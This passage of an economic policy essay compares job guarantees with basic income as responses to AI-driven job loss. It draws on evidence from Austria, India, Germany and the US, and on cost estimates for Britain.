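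The rule makes sense because workers in a buffer stock leave when private firms start hiring, and a council can't let its meals service collapse in every boom. Tcherneva avoids the problem by refusing to draw a clear line between guaranteed jobs and the rest of the public sector. But if the central government pays for guaranteed workers while councils pay for their own gardeners and carers, councils short of money will be tempted to replace their own staff with centrally funded ones, which would also be crowding out, even if no private firm lost workers.

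Tcherneva answers the charge that the work would be useless by arguing that past programmes met real local needs, and that they struggled because governments made them temporary and underfunded them. The Marienthal projects partly support her, since participants repaired furniture, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. The value of such work is much harder to estimate. MMTUK assumes that guaranteed workers would be half as productive as others and values an hour of their work at half their wage, so raising the wage would raise the estimated value of the same work.

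### India's guarantee

India has run a guarantee on a far larger scale. A law passed in 2005 promised each rural household up to 100 days of paid unskilled work a year. It started in 200 districts and, according to Basu and colleagues, set a minimum wage of 60 rupees a day. The work was to be within five kilometres of the applicant's village "as far as possible".

Most of the research compares different versions or stages of the scheme. Kasy and Lehner cite a 2023 study by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that reforming the scheme greatly benefited the wider local economy and did not crowd out private employment. The study therefore compares a better-run guarantee with a worse-run one, not with no guarantee at all. Basu and colleagues mention early reports of people leaving private jobs for the scheme.

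Their model suggests why the results might be better in rural India than in Britain. Where a few landowners hire most of the labour, they can hold wages down. A public job offer forces them to pay more, but hiring remains profitable. Britain's national minimum wage already partly prevents employers from holding wages down. India's scheme also offered only part of a year's work, so it could supplement private employment, whereas Atkinson's guarantee could replace a full-time job.

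A new Act replaced the old law across rural India on 1 July 2026 and raised the guarantee to 125 days, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The government has set aside 95,692 crore rupees (about 957 billion) for this financial year, as News On AIR's *Centre notifies implementation of Viksit Bharat* (2026) reports.

The funding method may matter more than the extra 25 days. Under the old law, funding followed the demand for work. The new Act replaces this with a state-by-state system, as the People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* explains. If a state's money runs out while people are still applying, either someone has to find more money or officials have to turn applicants away.

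Basu and colleagues warned that if a guarantee fixes the wage but lets officials decide who gets a job, the government can cut the number of jobs. The Indian state of Maharashtra did this in an earlier scheme after raising the wage. If private employers expect such cuts, they have little reason to match the public offer, so the guarantee has much less effect on private pay. A British law would therefore have to include two rules missing from Atkinson's proposal, on how soon people must be given a job and how close to home it must be.

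### Would employers and governments tolerate it?

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki argued in 1943 that governments could achieve full employment but would struggle to keep it. Business leaders would resist because they could no longer control workers by threatening to dismiss them, even though full employment would probably raise profits. Kriesler and colleagues apply his argument to job guarantees. A dismissed worker who can take a public job loses only the difference between the two wages, so employers keep their power over workers only if the public wage is clearly lower than the private one.

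This is awkward for Atkinson's proposal. At the 2025 minimum wage of £12.21 an hour, a full-time worker earned about £25,400 a year. If public jobs paid the same, a sacked minimum-wage worker could take one without losing pay. FitzRoy and Jin's public jobs would pay less than the legal minimum, so employers would keep more of their power. A government could reduce business opposition this way, but it would give up much of what Atkinson wanted the guarantee to do for low-paid workers.

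Tcherneva sees pressure on employers as a benefit of the policy. This explains why workers might support the policy, but not how it would survive once employers organised against it. The history is mixed. Argentina's programme for unemployed heads of households employed over two million people after the economic crisis. MMTUK says the programme shrank because the economy recovered. Tcherneva adds that the government moved women from jobs to cash payments, although the women preferred the jobs.

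India's guarantee lasted more than twenty years, which counts against the strongest reading of Kalecki. But it paid low wages for a limited number of days, so employers kept most of their power. In Austria, the finance minister announced €50 million for guaranteed jobs after the Marienthal trial, according to INET Oxford. Vienna.at reports that the government will promote jobs in non-profit projects in 2026 and 2027 through an initiative for people over 55. That initiative is much more limited than a permanent job offer to everyone.

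### What would it cost in Britain?

The estimates in the MMTUK plan come from three advocates of the policy, Patricia Pino, Phil Armstrong and Steve Laughton. They propose a wage of £15 an hour, or £31,200 a year. Their low estimate covers 722,000 people who have been unemployed for more than six months. Their high estimate adds discouraged workers, people missing from the unemployment count and people who want more hours, for a total equivalent to 2.4 million full-time jobs. They estimate a gross cost of between £24.7 billion and £82.6 billion a year, and a net cost of between £6.8 billion and £29.2 billion.

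In the high case, the gap between gross and net is £53.4 billion. Of this, £25.6 billion is benefits that people stop claiming, and £10.4 billion is the income tax and National Insurance they pay. A further £10.6 billion is tax on the economic activity that their spending creates, and £6.8 billion comes from better health.

The benefit savings look too high. MMTUK assumes that each person unemployed for over six months gives up about £14,300 a year, the combined value of Universal Credit, full help with rent and council tax support. Many unemployed people live with parents or a working partner and claim much less. The health savings depend on valuing each extra year of healthy life at £30,000, and MMTUK accepts that the Treasury would not receive this as cash. The extra tax would come in only if the economy had enough spare capacity to produce more when people spend more. Without the health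 savings and the extra tax, the net cost in the high case would be £46.6 billion instead of £29.2 billion.

Neither case includes people who leave a full-time job to join the programme. Yet the wage is 23 per cent above the legal minimum, and from the fourth year everyone allowed to work could join on equal terms. Every 100,000 people who switched would add about £3.1 billion to the wage bill, and most of them would not have been claiming unemployment benefits. MMTUK seems aware of the risk, since it puts people in stable jobs, especially care workers, at the back of the queue during the first phase.

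MMTUK also estimated the net cost of a job guarantee that pays the minimum wage, which is closer to Atkinson's Proposal 3 and would tempt fewer people to switch. The estimate is £3.8 billion to £19.2 billion. Even the lower figure is more than the £2.5 billion surplus that Atkinson's tax and benefit package was expected to leave, though prices have risen since 2015.

In the high case at £15 an hour, MMTUK expects participation to fall from nearly two million in the first year to about 400,000 by the sixth, as private firms hire people from the programme. This depends on the programme adding an average of 4.2 percentage points a year to economic growth over five years, which is more than the British economy usually grows in total. It also depends on firms wanting to hire the participants. In Atkinson's robot model, if the public wage is higher than the cost of getting the same work from a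 robot, firms meet extra demand by buying more robots, and the people stay on the public payroll.

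## Is guaranteed work or a basic income the better answer to job loss from AI?

Most of this debate concerns job losses that people expect but have not yet seen. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000. Americans also often leave and lose jobs for reasons other than AI. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, counts more than 60 million moves a year from employment into joblessness. Most of these people find other work within months. Which policy looks better depends a good deal on whether people displaced by AI will do the same, or whether many of them will never find other work.

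### Who supports what

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is one of many technology executives who favour a basic income. He called it an "obvious conclusion" from his prediction that computers will take over practically all manufacturing (Euronews, 2024). In Britain, the minister Jason Stockwood has also supported a basic income as protection against job losses from AI. Newer proposals often replace the fixed payment with a share in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wants a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

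Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, opposes both kinds of payment. In *On AI* (2026), he argues that governments should aim for full employment and create new jobs in areas such as care. He thinks equal payments to everyone would use up the money needed to create them. Full employment is a broader aim than a job guarantee, since a government can pursue it without giving anyone a right to a job.

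The Democratic congresswoman Ayanna Pressley does want that right. Her *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026) accompanied a resolution that she reintroduced in September. The resolution calls for an "enforceable legal right to a quality job", with federal funding and local organisation. Her summary of an earlier version, *Federal Jobs Guarantee Resolution* (2024), sets pay at no less than $25 an hour, with health insurance and paid leave. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) gives the same minimum for the new version. This minimum is more than three times the federal minimum wage of $7.25, so her guarantee is much more generous than Atkinson's. Her case rests mainly on discrimination, low pay and unemployment among Black Americans, rather than on AI. The resolution would not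 create a programme by itself. NJFAC's *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation to Establish a Pilot* describes a more modest bill, which would test job guarantees in up to 15 areas of high unemployment.

Others doubt that AI requires a new policy. Bruenig argues that generous unemployment benefits, child allowances, health care and public ownership of capital already deal with lost wages and concentrated wealth, whatever causes them. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, also prefers stronger unemployment insurance. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Ron Wyden that would double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if joblessness jumps. This would help people who need a year to find another job but do little for those whose occupation has gone for good, who would need the other policies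 Bruenig lists.

Atkinson's influence on these positions is hard to find. Pressley traces her proposal to Franklin Roosevelt and civil rights leaders such as Coretta Scott King, and Sperling also draws on Roosevelt. Sperling's "compact of contribution", which would treat care and public service as work that deserves support, resembles Atkinson's participation condition, but the similarity alone doesn't show that he took the idea from Atkinson.

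### What if 5 per cent of British workers lost their jobs?

Suppose AI removes the jobs of 5 per cent of the UK's labour force of about 36 million, or 1.8 million people. Suppose also that a million people who are already unemployed would take a guaranteed job.

A full-time guaranteed job at the 2025 minimum wage pays about £25,400 a year. If supervision and materials add a fifth to that, each job costs the government £30,500. The worker pays back about £3,600 in income tax and National Insurance. She also stops claiming benefits, assumed here to be £5,000 a year, roughly what Universal Credit pays a single adult who gets no help with rent. That leaves a net cost of £21,900 per job.

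Paying a basic income at FitzRoy and Jin's rate of £6,000 a year to 55 million adults would have a gross cost of £330 billion. To get a net cost, we can assume that higher taxes take back an average of £6,000 from each of the 34 million people in work, and that the payment replaces £6,000 of the state pension for each of 12 million pensioners and an average of £3,000 in other benefits for each of the remaining 9 million adults. For people who lose their jobs to AI, the payment replaces the £5,000 of Universal Credit.

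| Annual cost | No AI job loss | 5% lose their jobs | 10% lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee, gross | £30bn | £85bn | £140bn |
| Job guarantee, net | £22bn | £61bn | £101bn |
| Basic income, gross | £330bn | £330bn | £330bn |
| Basic income, net | £27bn | £29bn | £31bn |

The job guarantee costs more as more people lose their jobs, while the gross cost of the basic income stays the same. Its net cost rises slightly, because each person who loses a job stops paying the extra £6,000 in tax and receives £1,000 more than Universal Credit would have paid. The figures exclude the tax revenue that the government would lose from AI job losses under any policy.

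The basic income has a low net cost at 5 per cent mainly because it gives unemployed people so little. Someone in a guaranteed job takes home about £21,800 a year, while someone living on the basic income has £6,000. Paying every adult £21,800 would cost £1.2 trillion a year gross, around 40 per cent of UK GDP.

The net cost of the basic income also depends on collecting about £200 billion a year in extra tax from people in work, who might respond by working less. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity reports on a German trial in which recipients paid about €90 a month less in tax and contributions, or 7.5 per cent of the payment, partly because some moved to part-time work. A similar response from British workers would add about £15 billion to the net cost. The effect could be larger, because the German recipients did not also face a tax rise.

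A basic income therefore needs a large, steady tax base even in years when nearly everyone has a job, while a job guarantee needs money that arrives when jobs disappear. A bill from three House Democrats, Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, includes a tax suited to a job guarantee. Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) presents the bill, which he introduced that August, as protection against mass unemployment. According to Osmonbekov, large AI companies would pay either 2 per cent of the value of their tokens, the units of data that AI models process, or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. Both rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 per cent. The money would create jobs in construction, infrastructure and care, although the bill does not appear to promise everybody a job.

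Such taxes might not raise enough. In his article, Bruenig expects competition from free and cheap models to stop a handful of AI companies from taking a huge share of national income. If he is right, much of the gain will go to the businesses that use AI and to their customers, and a government would have to tax profits and wealth more widely.

A basic income has a practical advantage not shown in the table, which is that people would already be receiving it when they lost their jobs. Under a British job guarantee, the government would have to find useful work for another 1.8 million people, more than a quarter of the present public sector workforce, possibly within a year or two.

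### Does work have a value beyond pay?

Sperling's main objection to basic income is that it cannot replace the purpose and social contact people get from work. He recalls that in the 1930s Roosevelt's aides told him cheques would be cheaper than work camps, but Roosevelt chose the jobs to protect people's self-respect. Sperling adds that men who joined one of these programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6 per cent more over their lives. That supports the programme, but it doesn't show that cash would have helped them less.

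Trials of the two policies give some support to both sides. The guaranteed jobs in Marienthal gave people more structured days, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose. The German trial paid people €1,200 a month for three years. Recipients' mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose all improved considerably, and some of the improvement lasted after the payments stopped. So cash can also give people a sense of purpose, at least when they are free to keep their jobs.

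The results from the United States are less encouraging. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped to fund, gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. Vivalt and colleagues found that people who received the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity lists this trial among several in North America with weak or no effects on mental health, and suggests that larger and more predictable payments let people make bigger changes to their lives.

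Kasy and Lehner, who also helped evaluate the German trial, conclude in the same brief that the policies are complements, because long-term unemployed people gain more from a job and people with fewer disadvantages gain more from the security of cash. This is plausible, but the trials involved different people in different countries, and neither let participants choose between a job and cash. Someone who loses a good career to AI fits neither group very well. She may have savings and qualifications, like many people in the wider population, but she has lost the structure and status that long-term unemployed people lack.

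### What people say they want

*What Do Unemployed Workers Want* (Lehner, 2026), a working paper from the Levy Economics Institute, uses a telephone survey of 1,215 unemployed people in Austria, the group most likely to use either policy. The survey was conducted in five languages between May and July 2021. Interviewers described a voluntary public job for anyone out of work for more than a year, and an unconditional income for everyone. Each respondent heard one of three monthly amounts, chosen at random, and the amount was the same for both policies.

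| Monthly amount after tax | Support guaranteed jobs | Support guaranteed income | Would take the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 (average unemployment benefit) | 73% | 53% | 34% |
| €1,500 (low wage) | 88% | 63% | 69% |
| €2,000 (living wage) | 91% | 71% | 84% |

Overall, 84 per cent supported guaranteed jobs and 62 per cent supported guaranteed income. Most people wanted both, and hardly anyone wanted the income but not the jobs. Because Lehner varied the amounts at random, the study gives good evidence that higher pay makes people more willing to take a guaranteed job. Willingness rises most when the job starts to pay more than unemployment benefit.

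The 22-point gap between the two policies is harder to interpret. Interviewers told people that the guaranteed income would replace existing social benefits, while the guaranteed jobs would be added to them. Some respondents may therefore have objected to losing those benefits rather than to unconditional payments. Lehner accepts that the survey can only compare the two packages as a whole. The paper cites Atkinson's 1996 article as an example of a conditional payment, not for his job guarantee.

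The jobs option had a similar advantage in a global survey that Perrigo (2026) reported for TIME in April in *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*. Two non-profits, Collective Intelligence Project and Windfall Trust, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to imagine that AI did most tasks. Fifty-two per cent preferred a society with guaranteed jobs, while 39 per cent preferred one with a guaranteed income. But Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* explains that the guaranteed jobs came with shorter hours and better conditions. The non-profits recruited respondents online, and two-thirds were under 35, so the result doesn't represent any country's population.

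In the same survey, 57 per cent of respondents said their community should get free public services if AI automated many jobs, and only 10 per cent chose cash. Yet 67 per cent wanted a global AI fund to send its money straight to people. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, since 56 per cent said they distrusted their own government. Such distrust is a problem for a job guarantee, because a government has to run it.

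Americans also favoured jobs in a Blue Rose Research survey cited by Bruenig, in which 54 per cent wanted the response to AI unemployment to be "creating good-paying jobs" and 17 per cent wanted direct income support. Neither this question nor the global survey covered a minimum-wage job like the one Atkinson proposed. Lehner's results suggest the difference matters, because at the lowest amount, more than twice as many people supported guaranteed jobs as would have taken one.

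### Freedom and bargaining power

Economics for Inclusive Prosperity makes the economic case for unconditional payments. If people choose what is best for them, adding a work requirement to a benefit can only leave them worse off. This criticism doesn't apply to a job guarantee if people can turn down the job without losing benefits. Pressley's version would keep all existing benefits, including unemployment insurance, and nobody would have to take a public job to receive them.

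Both policies should also help people who already have jobs, because a worker who can afford to leave can ask for better treatment. A basic income also helps people who don't want a job, and makes leaving an abusive partner easier, as well as leaving a bad employer. But few people could leave a job to live on a basic income of £6,000 a year, whereas a guaranteed job would let a minimum-wage worker leave without losing any pay.

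Some supporters of job guarantees fear that a basic income would let employers cut wages. The German trial found no sign of this. Recipients were about as likely as other people to change jobs, and the pay cut they said they would tolerate before quitting hardly changed. The same results give little support to the hope that a basic income would make workers much more demanding. A permanent payment to a firm's whole workforce might have a larger effect than the trial's temporary payments to a few people scattered across many firms.

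AI weakens the argument that a job guarantee or a basic income would strengthen workers' bargaining power. A threat to quit only works on an employer who needs the worker, and in Atkinson's robot model a firm can buy a machine instead. Sperling still believes that full employment will matter even more to workers' power in the AI era.

### Carers and people who cannot work

Carers and disabled people would receive a basic income without having to prove anything. This is its clearest advantage over a job guarantee, but the advantage depends on which benefits the payment replaces. A disabled person who receives £10,000 a year in benefits would lose £4,000 a year if a basic income of £6,000 replaced them all. The basic income that Lehner's interviewers described would have replaced existing benefits in this way.

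Pressley tries to open guaranteed jobs to more people. Her proposal includes part-time work, jobs that disabled people can do, and help with childcare and transport. It also lists care in family and informal settings among the possible projects. If that covers looking after one's own relatives, many carers could be paid for what they already do, but this is unclear because the summary refers to "professional care". People who cannot do any paid work would still depend on the existing benefits that she promises to keep.

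### The displaced professional

An accountant in Britain who earns £50,000 takes home about £39,500. If AI replaced her and she took a guaranteed job at the minimum wage, her take-home pay would fall by 45 per cent. With only the £6,000 basic income, it would fall by 85 per cent, though she could retrain or take freelance work without losing the payment.

If AI mostly replaces office work, the people it displaces may be the least interested in a job guarantee. Among the unemployed Austrians studied, the two strongest predictors of turning down a public job were the prestige of a person's last occupation and the level of their unemployment benefit, which in Austria depends on past earnings. People from good jobs had more to lose, and perhaps also expected to find something better.

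A higher wage would attract more displaced accountants, but also a great many people whose jobs AI had not touched. Pressley's $25 an hour comes to $52,000 a year for full-time work. According to her 2024 summary, 24 per cent of full-time American workers earned less than $15 an hour. Each of them could raise their pay by at least two-thirds by switching to a guaranteed job. Earnings-related unemployment insurance avoids this problem because it pays more only to those who have lost more. It is probably the better policy for an accountant's first year out of work, and Atkinson's guarantee could run alongside it.

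### Would the jobs be make-work?

If machines can do most tasks, critics can fairly ask why the state should pay people to do them. In the British example, each guaranteed job costs the government about £26,900 a year after tax, and the worker takes home £21,800. The government could just give her the £21,800 instead. Leaving aside anything she gains from working, the job makes financial sense only if it produces something worth more than the remaining £5,100 a year.

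Suppose a machine could do the same work. If it costs £10,000 a year, employing her is still cheaper than buying the machine and paying her £21,800 to stay at home. If its cost falls to £4,000, the government would save about £1,100 a year by buying the machine and paying her to stay at home, and she would have 2,080 hours a year to spend as she liked. As machines get cheaper, a guaranteed job becomes more like a basic income paid on condition that people turn up for work.

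The usual reply is that the job is good for the worker even if the output is worth little, which may be true up to a point. But the social benefits seen in Marienthal probably depend on people believing the work is useful, and the trial could not show whether those benefits would last if people knew a machine could do the work better.

A government can avoid the problem for a time by choosing work that machines do badly or that people want a person to do, as in Atkinson's argument about human contact. The care jobs that Pressley, Casar and Sperling all want are the obvious candidates. How long this would last depends on how fast robots improve and whether old people and parents keep preferring human carers.

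Ramamurti, in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, reports a Blue Rose Research survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Respondents overall preferred a job guarantee to a basic income, even though the make-work objection is strongest in that scenario. Middle-aged people were more evenly divided, and consistent Democratic voters leaned towards a basic income.

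If useful work became scarce, a job guarantee could share it out through shorter hours. But 20 hours a week at the 2025 minimum wage pays only £12,700 a year, so most people would need a second income, and the government would again be combining a job with a cash payment.
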